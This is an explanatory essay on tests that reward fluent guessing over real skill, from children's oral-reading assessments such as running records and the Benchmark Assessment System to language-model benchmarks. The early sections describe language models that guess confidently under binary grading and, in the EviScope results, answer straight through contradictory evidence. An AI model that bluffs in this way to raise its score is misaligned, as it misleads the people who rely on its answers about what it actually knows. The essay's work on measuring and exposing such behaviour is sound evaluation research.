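# When Tests Reward Fluent Guessing Over Real Competence: From Reading Assessment to Language Models

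## What it means for a test to reward guessing

A test rewards guessing when a test taker can earn marks without the skill the test is meant to measure. Schools have long known this problem. A pupil who has not read the chapter may still pick the right answer because the other three sound odd, and a pupil with no idea loses nothing by ticking a box. The same thing happens in tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Scores on these tests help decide which models companies release and which lines of research look promising.

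A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "The cat is on the", after which a trained model might predict "mat". The model starts with random settings, so its first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the settings slightly to bring the prediction closer to the actual next word, and it repeats this over billions of steps. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using sample instructions with good responses and human judgements about which of several responses is better.

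A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. Researchers can't observe mathematical reasoning directly, so they need some reason to think that the percentage of correct answers tracks it.

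### When a score is evidence of a skill

Psychologists discuss this as construct validity, where the "construct" is the unseen skill or trait behind the score. They disagree about what validity is. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, and that they must support their interpretation with many kinds of evidence, including evidence about the social consequences of using the test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

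The causal version is more useful for studying guessing because it points to something an experimenter can check. A score is evidence of a skill only to the extent that the skill produced the score. Millière and Buckner mention a student who copies the answer key from the internet. The student gets perfect marks, but the teacher learns nothing from them about what the student understands.

Language-model benchmarks are often published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of this property, called construct validity. The other benchmarks may still measure the right thing, but their articles don't argue that they do. Only 16% of all the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Multiple-choice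 questions, which the reviewers describe as easy to score but open to gaming, appeared in 40% of the benchmarks.

### Two ways for a guess to pay

Consider a test of 100 questions with four options each, one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A test taker knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60. If the guesses are blind, one in four will be right on average, which adds 15 marks and makes an expected score of 55. In general, someone who knows *k* answers and whose guesses succeed with probability *g* can expect

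*k* + *g* × (100 − *k*)

marks. With *k* at zero and *g* at one quarter the formula gives 25, the chance level of a four-option test: the score that blind guessing earns on average.

Suppose the questions contain clues. Perhaps two of the four options are always much shorter than the right one, or do not fit the grammar of the question. A test taker who notices this can rule out half the options without knowing the subject. Guesses are then right half the time, so the 60 unknown questions yield 30 marks on average and the expected score rises to 70. Blind guessing is unlikely to produce that score, because the number of correct answers among 60 blind guesses has a standard deviation of only about 3.4, and 70 is more than four standard deviations above 55.

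This is the clue fault, in which something other than the skill leads to the right answer. Messick calls it "construct-irrelevant easiness" and gives the further example of a reading passage that some pupils already know well. The damage is hard to see from the score alone. A tester who corrects a score of 70 for blind guessing will conclude that the test taker knows 60 answers, which is 20 too many. Comparing the score with the chance level does not help much either, because someone who knows nothing but uses the clues will average 50, twice the chance level, and will seem to have a fair grasp of the subject.

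People can disagree about which clues are irrelevant, a question Messick called "tricky and contentious". The answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well someone reads words from their letters, working out a word from the rest of the sentence seems to contaminate the result. But the education researcher Kenneth Goodman built a theory of reading in which this kind of prediction is part of the skill.

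The other fault is in the scoring rule. Suppose the same test taker, who knows 40 answers, admits to not knowing the other 60 by leaving them blank. The score is 40, which is 15 marks below the blind guesser and 30 below the one who used clues, though all three know the same amount. Under binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a blank earns nothing, while a guess earns, on average, its probability of being right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever that probability is above zero. An open question without options or clues can have this fault too. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, while "I don't know" will never earn a mark.

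| Test taker | Right | Wrong | Blank | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 40, leaves the rest blank | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Knows 40, guesses blindly | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Knows 40, guesses with clues | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Knows 60, guesses blindly | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The number of wrong answers matters as much as the score, because anyone who has to act on the answers may well prefer the first test taker, who makes no errors, to the second, who makes 45 that look no different from the correct answers. Yet the second gets the higher score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with two imaginary language models. Model A admits when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses but is otherwise identical, and binary grading gives B the higher score. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes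 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that developers choose data, designs and finished models partly by such scores. Binary grading therefore misranks existing models and also affects how later ones behave.

The two faults often occur together, but fixing one does not fix the other. If the question writers remove every clue, the clue user's score falls from 70 to 55, which still beats the honest test taker's 40. If the examiners instead deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, the blind guesser drops to 40, the same as the honest test taker, but the clue user still scores 60.

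### Grounded competence

Fluent guessing is producing plausible answers from clues other than the thing being tested. Its opposite, grounded competence, is answering in a way that depends on the evidence or skill in question, so that the answer changes when the evidence does. The evidence may be the letters of a word, a passage, a picture or the numbers in a problem. To tell the two apart, a tester can remove or alter the evidence, ask the same question again, and see whether the answer changes.

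Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, built a small benchmark this way, with four different sets of documents for each of its 40 questions. One question is about the year of the Sichuan earthquake. In the plain version, a document gives the year as 2008, and the model should answer "2008" and cite the document. The second version adds unrelated passages about *To Kill a Mockingbird* and Beyoncé, and the answer should stay the same. The third removes the supporting document, so the model should abstain. In the fourth, one document gives 2008 and another gives 2010, and the model should point out the conflict.

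A prompt that improved a model's accuracy also made its answers less grounded in the evidence. Deswal tried two prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. One asked for an answer from the documents and allowed the model to abstain or report a conflict. The other told the model to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. With the second prompt, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 70% to 85%, but the model also gave a straight answer in 77.5% of the contradictory cases, up from 27.5%. Someone comparing the prompts on accuracy alone would have chosen the one under which the model ignored contradictions more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google, abstained every time the support was missing and overlooked the contradiction in only 5% of cases. With 40 questions, 5% is two questions, so these figures illustrate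 the method better than they rank the models.

Changing an answer when the evidence changes is not enough to show grounded competence. Under the more elaborate prompt, another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered the earthquake question correctly from the document. When the document was removed, it reported a conflict, although there was no other date to conflict with. It abstained correctly on only 8 of the 40 questions without support. A competent model must change its answer correctly when relevant evidence changes, and keep its answer when the alteration is irrelevant. The version with Beyoncé tests the second requirement.

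An answer that stays the same when the evidence is removed also needs careful interpretation. A model that still answers 2008 without the document may well remember the date from its training, as many people would from the news. That knowledge would deserve credit on a test of general knowledge, but not on a test of reading, because the answer did not come from the passage. Removing the evidence can show that it was unnecessary, but not whether the model relied on memory, a clue in the wording or luck instead.

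Researchers can also measure how much an answer depends on a passage. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines an answer's "grounding sensitivity" to a passage by how far the model's probability for the answer's words falls when the passage is removed, and how much the model's whole spread of predictions shifts at each word. If no removal changes those predictions, the sensitivity is zero. According to the paper, part of the measured change may arise because deleting a passage shortens the text and moves everything after it. This caveat also applies to the yes-or-no version of the test.

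### Whether everything a model does is guessing

An obvious objection to applying this to language models is that they work by predicting from context. If a model produces every word by estimating what is likely to come next, it seems that its right answers are guesses as much as its wrong ones, and that a test that tried to exclude guessing would exclude the model altogether.

It is true, or nearly true, that language models predict the next word. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls this an engineering fact about these systems. They do not dispute the engineering, but they object that the description explains too little. If developers trained one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both would predict the next word. Because the description fits both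 models equally well, it can't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and hopeless on whisking an egg.

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks a capacity just because it can be described in low-level terms. That conclusion requires further evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the capacity. A piano can produce harmony even though it can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, and brains can think even though they can be described as neurons firing. Kalai and colleagues similarly remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

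The definition of grounded competence avoids the difficulty because it concerns what an answer depends on, whatever mechanism produces it. A model might output "2008" on two occasions, once when it would have answered differently had the document given another year, and once when it would have output "2008" whatever the document contained. Both outputs come from prediction, but only the first is grounded in the document. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives the practical example of GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT was still predicting words, but it could query the databases before answering.

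None of this shows that any particular model is grounded in any particular task; that takes experiments. The objection is also right that next-word training rewards a model for using whatever in the text helps predict the next word, and as Millière and Buckner note, it gives the model no built-in preference for truth. We should therefore expect language models to be unusually good at finding clues, including some that the question's writer never noticed. But we can check a model the same way we check a child reading aloud, by changing the letters on the page and listening for whether the spoken word changes too.

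## Oral reading tests that credited words guessed from context

Teachers have long tested reading by listening to a child read aloud and marking each word the child gets wrong. Although every printed word has one right answer, a child can say it without working it out from its letters, because the picture shows a butterfly, say, or because every page so far has begun with "Look at the". In the 1960s Kenneth Goodman in the United States and the psychologist Marie Clay in New Zealand each argued that good readers rely on such clues. Their scoring methods count a sensible guess as a sign of progress.

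### Goodman's experiment

Goodman began his reading research in Detroit in 1962. He chose stories from a series of school readers and made a list of words from each. Then he had 100 children in grades one to three read a list aloud, followed by the story it came from. Goodman (2000) recalls in *Ken Goodman on His Life in Reading* that he used the list mainly to quickly find a story that would be somewhat hard for each child. It also let him check the common belief among teachers that children can read words in a story that they can't read in a list. In the story, the first graders read two-thirds of the words they had missed on the list, and the third graders read four-fifths.

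Goodman published the result in 1965. The study had a budget of $250, and he did not expect it to matter much to anyone else. Other researchers later disputed the result, and the design left room for doubt. Every child saw the list first, so the story gave them a second try at the same words. Goodman also counted only the words a child had missed on the list. If a child reads certain words correctly half the time, wherever they appear, she will get about half of the ones she missed on the list right in the story, even if the story gives her no help. A fair comparison must also count the words she read correctly on the list but missed in the story. Tom Nicholson later repeated the experiment to deal with problems like these.

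Even if context produced the whole gain, the result would not show how skilled readers read, because context would help both a weak reader who relies on it and a strong reader who uses it well.

### The three cues

The journalist Emily Hanford, in *At a Loss for Words*, traces "three-cueing" to Goodman's 1967 paper *Reading: A Psycholinguistic Guessing Game*. Three-cueing is the theory that readers identify words by combining graphic cues from the letters, syntactic cues from the kind of word the sentence needs, and semantic cues from what would make sense. On this view, readers sample the print instead of taking in every letter, predict a word, and check whether the prediction fits. Goodman wrote that skill involves "not greater precision, but more accurate first guesses", and that children use fewer graphic cues as they improve.

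Goodman had reasons for this. Even his most advanced readers made errors, and the errors were not random. Reading "a" for "the" swaps one article for another, which takes some knowledge of grammar. He began to call such responses "miscues" because he thought they came from the same cues as correct responses. He also worked with children who spoke many dialects. If everyone at home says "he'p" for "help", a child who reads it that way has read the word, and a teacher who marks it wrong is testing the child's accent. Above all, he thought the purpose of reading was understanding, so he considered a reader who reached the meaning from a few cues to be efficient.

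The pattern in the errors is good evidence that children use grammar and meaning while they read. It is weaker evidence about how they identify words in general, because an error shows only what a child does when she has failed to read a word. The many words she reads correctly don't show how she identified them, and she may have read them from their letters.

### How a teacher scores an error

Miscue analysis is the scoring method that Goodman built on the theory. By 1988, according to Goodman (1988), in *Reading Miscues*, teachers in all the English-speaking countries were using some form of it. The child reads an unfamiliar story aloud into a tape recorder and then retells it. The examiner marks every departure from the print. In the most detailed version of the procedure, which the teaching guide *Reading Miscue Analysis* describes, the examiner asks six questions about each one:

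1. Does it fit the grammar?
2. Does it make sense?
3. How much does it change the meaning?
4. Did the reader correct it?
5. Does it look like the printed word?
6. Does it sound like the printed word?

Suppose the text reads "The horse ate the hay" and the child says "pony" for "horse". The sentence is still grammatical and its meaning has hardly changed. The two words look and sound quite different, but under the guide, any miscue that preserves the sense counts as "high quality". If the child says "house" instead, she has matched all but one of the letters, but the sentence no longer makes sense, so the miscue is "low quality" unless she corrects it.

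According to the guide, proficient readers leave high-quality miscues alone, and a reader who often corrects them is probably paying too much attention to the print. So if a child says "pony", notices that the word begins with *h*, and changes it to "horse", the correction counts against her if she makes such corrections often. Yet if the test is meant to measure reading words from letters, that correction is some of the best evidence a listener could get, because she changed her answer to fit the letters.

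Clay's method, the running record, is quicker and in one respect stricter. The teacher ticks each word read correctly and writes down each error. The accuracy rate is the number of words minus the number of errors, divided by the number of words. Words the child corrects herself do not count as errors, and the teacher reports them separately as a self-correction ratio. The teacher then codes each error M, S or V, by whether the child seems to have used meaning, structure (the grammar of the sentence) or visual information (the letters). "Pony" for "horse" gets M and S but not V, and it still lowers the accuracy rate.

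| What the child says for "horse" | Meaning | Structure | Visual | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pony" | fits | fits | does not fit | one error |
| "house" | does not fit | fits | mostly fits | one error |
| "horse", guessed from the picture | not coded | not coded | not coded | correct |
| "horse", read from the letters | not coded | not coded | not coded | correct |

In the last two rows, the test fails to separate guessing from reading. The teacher codes only the errors, so a successful guess gets the same tick as a word read from its letters. Hanford gives an example of each kind of guess from a school in Oakland, California. A first grader named Rodney came to a page with a picture of a girl licking an ice cream and a dog licking a bone. The text was "My little dog likes to eat with me", and he said "My dog likes to lick his bone". A running record would show this guess as errors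 and give him an accuracy of 50%, since he left out one of the eight words and replaced three others. Another boy at the school said he could read his book with his eyes shut, and he would score 100% if he had memorised it correctly.

The codes affect what the child learns next. Hanford explains that if a child read "house" as "horse", Clay would conclude that she relies too much on visual cues, and the teacher should encourage her to think about what makes sense. A child who relies too much on pictures should get the opposite advice. The method therefore treats letters as one of three sources of information rather than telling teachers to ignore them, though Clay and Goodman both thought letters were the least reliable source.

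### From accuracy to a reading level

Schools use the accuracy rate to choose books. The practice goes back to Emmett Betts, who noticed in the 1940s that children seemed to read better when they got about 95% of the words right. *The Word Recognition Record (WR2)* (Reutzel, Dole and Fawson, 2025) gives his three bands. A book is at a child's independent level at 95% or more, at her instructional level, suitable for lessons, at 90 to 94%, and at her frustration level below 90%. Each band also has a comprehension requirement. The bands are narrow, so guessing a few words in a hundred correctly can move a child into a higher one.

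A child might be able to decode 80 of the 100 words in a passage, meaning that she can work them out from their letters. If she guesses none of the other 20 correctly, she scores 80%. If the pictures and a repeated sentence pattern let her guess 15 of them, she scores 95%, and on accuracy alone the passage is at her independent level. A teacher would then give her harder books, even though she cannot decode one word in five.

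How often she could guess correctly in ordinary text depends on how predictable the words are. *Phonological recoding and self-teaching* (Share, 1995) reports an analysis by Finn of more than 5,000 words, in which 675 children in grades four to eight tried to supply words missing from a text. They were right 29.5% of the time on average. At that rate, our child would guess about six of her 20 words correctly and score 86%, which is the frustration level. To reach 90%, she would need to guess ten correctly. If the guesses are independent, she would do that on only about 4% of passages.

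| Undecodable words guessed | Score out of 100 | Level on Betts's bands |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | frustration |
| 10% | 82 | frustration |
| 29.5% | about 86 | frustration |
| 75% | 95 | independent |

The 10% row comes from a finding by Philip Gough, which Share also reports. Readers could predict about 40% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 10% of content words, which carry most of the meaning. Finn found that rarer words were also harder to guess. The words a beginner can't decode are likely to be rare content words, so even 86% may be too high. But Finn's children saw a blank, while a child reading aloud can see the word. If she knows the sound of its first letter, she can rule out most wrong guesses.

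Share argues that the figure is low because writers mostly leave out what readers could fill in for themselves. Anyone can supply "table" in "We walked into the restaurant and sat down at a ...", but writers rarely include such sentences, because readers already know that people in restaurants sit at tables. Books for beginners are an exception, since their writers make them predictable on purpose. Hanford describes a kindergarten class reading *In the Garden*, in which only the last word of each sentence changes and the picture shows what it is. A teacher who tests a child with such books can't tell how the child will manage with ordinary ones. Share does give context a smaller role, which is to help a child settle on the right word when she has sounded out only part of it or its spelling is irregular.

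### The Benchmark Assessment System

Irene Fountas and Gay Su Pinnell, American education professors, learned the M, S and V codes from Clay in the 1980s. In 2007 they released the Benchmark Assessment System (BAS), a kit of short books at levels from A to Z, with one fiction and one nonfiction book at each level. The teacher uses a word list to choose the starting level. The child then reads progressively harder books aloud, without a time limit, and answers questions about each, until her accuracy or comprehension falls into the "hard" range. Her reading level is the highest one at which she was in the instructional range. For accuracy, that range is 90 to 94% through level K and 95 to 97% from level L on, so our guesser's 95% would count as easy at level K and instructional at level L.

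The journalist Christopher Peak (2023) reports in *Benchmark Assessment System reading test is widely used and often wrong* that about one in six American elementary schools uses the test. He describes a boy in San Francisco who used pictures to guess what the sentences said. The boy kept moving up the levels until his principal suggested ending his special education. In fifth grade, a full evaluation found that in some respects he was still reading at a first-grade level. One case can't show how often this happens, but several studies have tried to measure how consistent and accurate the levels are.

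The publisher, Heinemann, points to a field study of 498 students in 22 schools. Fountas and Pinnell's *BAS Research* takes the study as evidence that the fiction and nonfiction books at each level are equivalent. The study found a near-perfect correlation of 0.97 between the two kinds of book, but according to Peak, only 43% of the children in kindergarten to second grade came out at the same level on both.

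Both figures can be true, because a correlation mostly reflects whether the children come out in the same order. If the fiction books placed ten children at levels A to J, one at each, and the nonfiction books swapped the children at A and B, C and D, and so on, no child would get the same level twice, but the correlation would still be 0.94. For a teacher choosing a book for one child, the 43% is more useful. Reviewers for the Colorado Department of Education marked the test down in *Heineman Benchmark Assessment System*, partly because they found no evidence about how consistent its classifications were.

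Running records in general have the same trouble. Researchers filmed 19 first graders in Reading Recovery, Clay's programme for struggling readers, as each read two books of the same level on consecutive days. Three trained raters scored the films and agreed almost perfectly. The children's accuracy on the first day, however, told the raters almost nothing about their accuracy on the second. Lasting differences between the children accounted for only about 28% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest came from how a particular child did with a particular book on a particular day. With those shares, the reliability of an average over *n* readings is roughly

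0.28*n* / (0.28*n* + 0.72)

which gives 0.28 for one reading, 0.70 for six and 0.80 for ten. A common minimum for decisions about individual children is 0.80, and the researchers concluded that a teacher needs about eight to ten readings. Their sample was small, and it probably makes the method look worse than it would across a whole school, because all the children were weak readers with books chosen to suit them. That leaves fewer real differences to detect.

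### Finding the children who struggle

Schools also use the BAS to screen for children who need extra help. A screening test is judged by its sensitivity, which is the share of struggling readers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other children it correctly does not flag. Overall accuracy alone can be misleading. If 30 of 100 children are struggling, a test that classifies every child as a good reader will be right about 70 of them but identify none of the 30 who need help.

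Parker, Zaslofsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Brief Report of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Oral Reading Fluency*, followed 968 second and third graders in Minnesota to see which measures identified those at risk of failing a district-wide reading test. The BAS classified 54% of the children correctly. Peak reports that its sensitivity was 31%, so it would flag about nine of every 30 struggling readers. Matthew Burns, one of the researchers, told Peak that a coin would do better. That is true of sensitivity, since a coin would flag half of the struggling readers, but it would also flag half of the good ones. Overall accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, the share of good readers correctly left unflagged, so the specificity of the BAS in this study must have been above 54%. It was therefore better than a coin at clearing good readers but much worse at finding struggling ones,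 which is the purpose of the test. A later study by another team found 73% accuracy among third graders, but the sensitivity was still only 46%.

A much shorter test, oral reading fluency, did better in the Minnesota study, classifying 80% of the children correctly. The child reads a passage for one minute, and the score is the number of words read correctly. The result does not show that the test did better because it excluded guesses, since a child reading a passage can still use context. Klingbeil, McComas and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of predictive validity and diagnostic accuracy of screening measures*, compared the BAS and oral reading fluency with a third reading test in nearly 500 children and found that neither the BAS nor oral reading fluency met the standards for diagnostic accuracy. Adding BAS levels to the other two measures raised the share of variation explained in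 spring scores from 60% to 65%, so the levels provided some information that the other measures did not.

Burns, Pulles and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of student performance while reading leveled books*, checked whether children's assigned reading levels suited them. They took 64 second and third graders whose teachers had just given them the BAS, picked three books at random from the bin for each child's level, and had the child read from each for a minute. They counted 93 to 97% accuracy as instructional. Only 28% of the children fell in that range. The books were too easy for 56% and too hard for 16%. Among the 12 weakest readers, though, the books were too hard for seven and too easy for none.

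This is what one would expect if guessing had inflated the weak readers' levels, but the result has other possible explanations. Burns and colleagues used a stricter band than the BAS does for its lower levels. All four children at levels B to G fell below 93%, but two of them, at about 91% and 92%, were within the test's own range. The researchers also counted a word as wrong if the child took more than two seconds over it, which penalizes slow readers who would eventually have read it correctly. The books in the bins had pictures too, so the children still had those clues outside the test. Burns suspects that vocabulary and knowledge of the subject make the difference. For example, a child who loves sharks may do well with a book set in an aquarium and badly with another at the same level.

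### The authors' defence

The example of the child who loves sharks fits Fountas and Pinnell's own view that "easy" and "hard" depend on what a reader already knows. They say their levels take account of ten features of a book, including its themes, vocabulary and illustrations, while standard readability formulas use little more than word and sentence length. They describe the test as a guide to teaching, with no national norms or percentiles. They have also objected to the way schools use the levels. *Fountas and Pinnell Benchmark Assessment System*, a critical article by Goldberg, an Oakland literacy coach, quotes them as saying "We have never written about leveling students." A lawyer for Heinemann told Peak that the research by Burns was "limited and flawed", but did not list the flaws.

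The defence is stronger for classroom teaching than for screening. A teacher who listens to a child every week can quickly correct a wrong level, and may learn a good deal from the child's errors whatever the level. But a child whom a screening test misses may get no further attention. Fountas and Pinnell's *Assessment FAQs* describe the product as "reliable and robust universal screening", so schools that use it for screening have not misunderstood its stated purpose.

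San Francisco announced in 2023 that it would stop using the BAS across the district, after its own data showed that the test predicted state reading scores poorly. The superintendent said he wanted a test of foundational skills such as sounding out words. A Heinemann (2024) brochure for the new edition has since advertised separate assessments of fluency, vocabulary, and phonics and word analysis, and Fountas and Pinnell's *Benchmark Assessment System 2.0* adds attention to letter sounds at the lowest levels. Each level still has only two books, and Goldberg had complained that struggling readers end up memorising them. A separate phonics check could identify children who have done that, provided it presents words without pictures or familiar sentences.

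## The experiments that separated guessing from word reading

A phonics check without pictures or sentences makes sense only if readers identify words mainly from their letters. If Goodman was right that good readers need fewer letters, a test that rewards good guesses does measure reading skill. Both sides agreed that context can help a child who is stuck on a word, but they disagreed about whether good readers depend on context more than poor readers do. Psychologists began to measure this in the late 1970s.

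### Timing a single word

In 1978 Richard West and Keith Stanovich asked fourth graders, sixth graders and adults to read a word aloud as fast as they could. The word followed a sentence that fitted it, a sentence that did not, or only "the". For example, "bridge" might follow "the boy swam underneath the" or "the clothes hung inside the". If skilled readers identify words by predicting them, a fitting sentence should help adults more than children, and an unfitting one should slow adults down more.

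The results went against both predictions. Stanovich and West (1979) report in *Mechanisms of sentence context effects in reading* that the fitting sentence helped all three age groups by statistically similar amounts, and that poorer readers tended to gain more from it. The unfitting sentence slowed the children but made almost no difference to the adults.

To explain this, Stanovich and West used a theory with two processes. In the first, reading a sentence makes related words easier to recognise. This happens quickly and automatically, and it doesn't slow readers down if a different word turns up. In the second, readers consciously expect a particular word, which takes longer and slows them down if they are wrong. Adults read "bridge" before the conscious expectation has time to form, but children read slowly enough for it to take effect. Adults should therefore behave like children when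 something slows them down. To test this, they showed 24 students some of the words in very faint print.

| Print | After a fitting sentence | After "the" only | After an unfitting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 451 ms | 466 ms | 474 ms |
| Faint | 687 ms | 736 ms | 824 ms |

With normal print, an unfitting sentence slowed the students by 8 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. With faint print, it slowed them by 88. The benefit of a fitting sentence also grew, from 15 to 49 milliseconds, though neither benefit quite reached statistical significance. Perhaps the students had tried harder to predict the word when the task was difficult. A second experiment, with 36 students, therefore varied the pause between the sentence and the word. The slowdown from an unfitting sentence increased with the pause, which suggests that it depended on how long the students had to form an expectation.

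Faint print made the word harder to read, so the students relied more on the rest of the sentence. They knew as much about English grammar and boys swimming as they did when the print was clear.

### Better at predicting, less dependent on it

Goodman had good reason to associate prediction with skill, because skilled readers are better at it. In 1979 Charles Perfetti, Susan Goldman and Thomas Hogaboam compared how well children could predict a word with how much context helped them to read one. According to Stanovich's 1986 review, *Matthew effects in reading*, the skilled readers were better at predicting, but context made less difference to how they recognised words. They had less need to guess, because they had already read the word.

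Stanovich argued that context makes up for slow word recognition, so it helps more when a reader takes longer to work out a word from its letters. He thought the best evidence came from Perfetti's later work. When Perfetti made words hard to see, so that good readers took as long to recognize them as poor readers normally did, context helped the good readers as much as it normally helped the poor ones. Across easy words, hard words, clear print and poor print, the benefit of context rose linearly with the time a reader needed to recognize the word on its own.

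Eye-tracking studies had meanwhile tested Goodman's idea that fluent readers only sample the print. Stanovich reports that fluent readers take in the letters of a word almost completely, even when the word is fairly predictable. He thought earlier theorists had confused the amount of print a reader uses with the effort it takes. Good readers use all of the letters with little effort, which leaves more attention for the meaning. He credited Goodman and his allies with seeing early on that readers need to free their attention for meaning, and thought they were mistaken only about how readers do it.

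The timing experiments probably exaggerated the role of context, because most of them used easily predictable words at the ends of sentences. In *The generalizability of context effects on word recognition*, Stanovich and West (1983) put an extra word before the last one, as in "The bodyguard drove the black limousine", and timed how fast students read the extra word. When other students tried to complete such sentences, they supplied the extra word only 8.5% of the time. Context had a much smaller effect than in the earlier experiments. In other studies the paper reviews, readers predicted the next word correctly 20 to 35% of the time, much as Finn found with children, so a reader who depended on predictions would have to correct most of them.

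Many teachers had noticed that their weakest readers often plodded through a page one word at a time and seemed to ignore the meaning, which did not appear to fit this account. Goodman blamed too much phonics. Stanovich pointed out that a child can use only the context she has managed to read. If she has misread three of the last five words, she has little to guess from, however willing she is to guess. So on a hard text, good readers may get more help from context than poor readers do.

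Stanovich and two colleagues tested this explanation by following first graders through a school year. In the autumn and again in the spring, the children read story paragraphs and lists of random words. By spring, the weaker readers could read the lists about as efficiently as the stronger readers had in the autumn, and they got slightly more help from the stories than the stronger readers had then. The weaker readers' problem in the autumn was that they could not read enough of the context, not that they lacked the ability to use it.

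In a test such as the running record, an easy, predictable book lets children guess words from context. Guessing raises the score of a child who reads words slowly the most, and adds very little to the score of one who reads them quickly. The test therefore makes the gap between the two children look smaller than it is, and is most likely to hide the difficulty of the child who most needs help with letters.

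### Goodman's experiment repeated

Tom Nicholson, a lecturer at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, repeated Goodman's comparison of lists and stories in a study published in 1991, but separated good, average and poor readers. Rothman (1992), in *Studies Cast Doubt on Benefits of Using Only Whole Language*, reports that poor and average readers, along with good readers aged six, read significantly more words correctly in context than in lists, but good readers aged seven and eight did not.

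Goodman had counted errors across all the children in a grade, and weak readers make most of the errors. Suppose a class has ten good readers, who each miss 2 words on a list, and ten poor readers, who each miss 20. When they read the same words in a story, the good readers still miss 2 each, but the poor readers miss only 6.

| Readers | Errors on the list | Errors in the story | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
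| Ten good readers | 20 | 20 | none |
| Ten poor readers | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| Whole class | 220 | 80 | 64% |

The class as a whole makes 64% fewer errors in the story, within the range Goodman found, but half the children gained nothing. Someone who saw only the bottom row might well conclude that reading in general depends on context.

Nicholson's result fits Stanovich's explanation well. At six, even good readers are still fairly slow at reading words, so context can help them. By seven or eight, they do not need it for words at their level. However, the lack of a significant gain does not prove that context gave no benefit, because good readers miss few words on a list, which leaves little room for improvement and makes a small benefit hard to detect.

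Goodman had not read the study when Rothman interviewed him, but he questioned its findings. He said that earlier attempts to repeat his experiment, including some by Nicholson, had used "minimal contexts" rather than real texts. A single sentence gives a reader less context than a story with characters and a plot. But the sentences in the timing experiments were also far more predictable than ordinary prose, which would make context look more useful, and Stanovich's first graders had read whole paragraphs. Goodman also said that decades of miscue research supported his view. Stanovich's review found, however, that when texts are equally hard for both groups, poor readers' errors depend on context at least as much as good readers' do.

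### Whether a child has learned a word she read in context

Guessing words from context might still be a good way to learn them. A child who guesses "bridge" from a sentence today may recognise the word on its own tomorrow. Whole language, the teaching movement that grew out of Goodman's work, relied on this idea.

In *Investigating the role of context in learning to read*, Archer and Bryant (2001) tested whether context helps children read words and whether it helps them learn those words. They found words that children aged six and seven could not read in isolation, then presented each word either after a spoken sentence or by itself, and told the children whether they had read it correctly. The children read more words correctly after a sentence. But when they later saw all the words by themselves, they had improved equally on those taught with and without a sentence.

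Landi, Perfetti and colleagues (2006), in *The role of discourse context in developing word form representations*, suspected that the feedback had hidden a difference, because a child who knows she will hear the answer has less reason to struggle with the letters. They gave first and second graders in Pittsburgh a list of 82 words and kept the ones each child missed, 33 on average. A week later, the child tried to read half of these words in isolation and the other half at the end of a short passage, which an experimenter read aloud up to the last word. Nobody told the child whether she was right. After another week, she tried to read all the words in isolation. Of the 43 children who started, 23 completed the experiment.

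| | Less skilled readers | More skilled readers |
|---|---|---|
| Words read at the end of a passage | 15.4 | 11.2 |
| Words read alone | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Share of passage words still read a week later | 36% | 60% |
| Share of words read alone still read a week later | 57% | 83% |

Across both groups, the children retained 69% of the words they had read in isolation but only 47% of those they had read after a passage. In a second experiment, with 47 children, each word appeared three times. The less skilled readers retained 74% of the words they had read in isolation, but only 24% of those they had read in a repeated passage and 30% of those they had read in three different passages. For the more skilled readers, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

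Landi and colleagues conclude that context draws attention away from the letters, so the child remembers less of the word's spelling. Their figures do not quite prove this. A word that a child reads without help is probably one she had almost learned already, while the words she reads after a passage include many that she could only guess. We would expect her to forget more of the words she read after a passage even if the passage did no harm. At the end of the first experiment, the less skilled readers could read 5.4 of the passage words and 5.1 of the others, and neither experiment found a significant difference in these totals. The passages helped the children say about three times as many words correctly on the day, but a week later they could read about as many of the passage words as of the others.

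For testing, it matters little which explanation is right. Less skilled readers read 4.5 of the words shown alone. The half shown with a passage was chosen at random, so they would probably have read about as many of those without help. They read 15.4 with the passage, so about 11 of those, or 70%, depended on it. A teacher keeping a running record would have marked all 15 correct. The share that depended on the passage would be lower in most classrooms, because these passages were unusually predictable and an adult had read them aloud.

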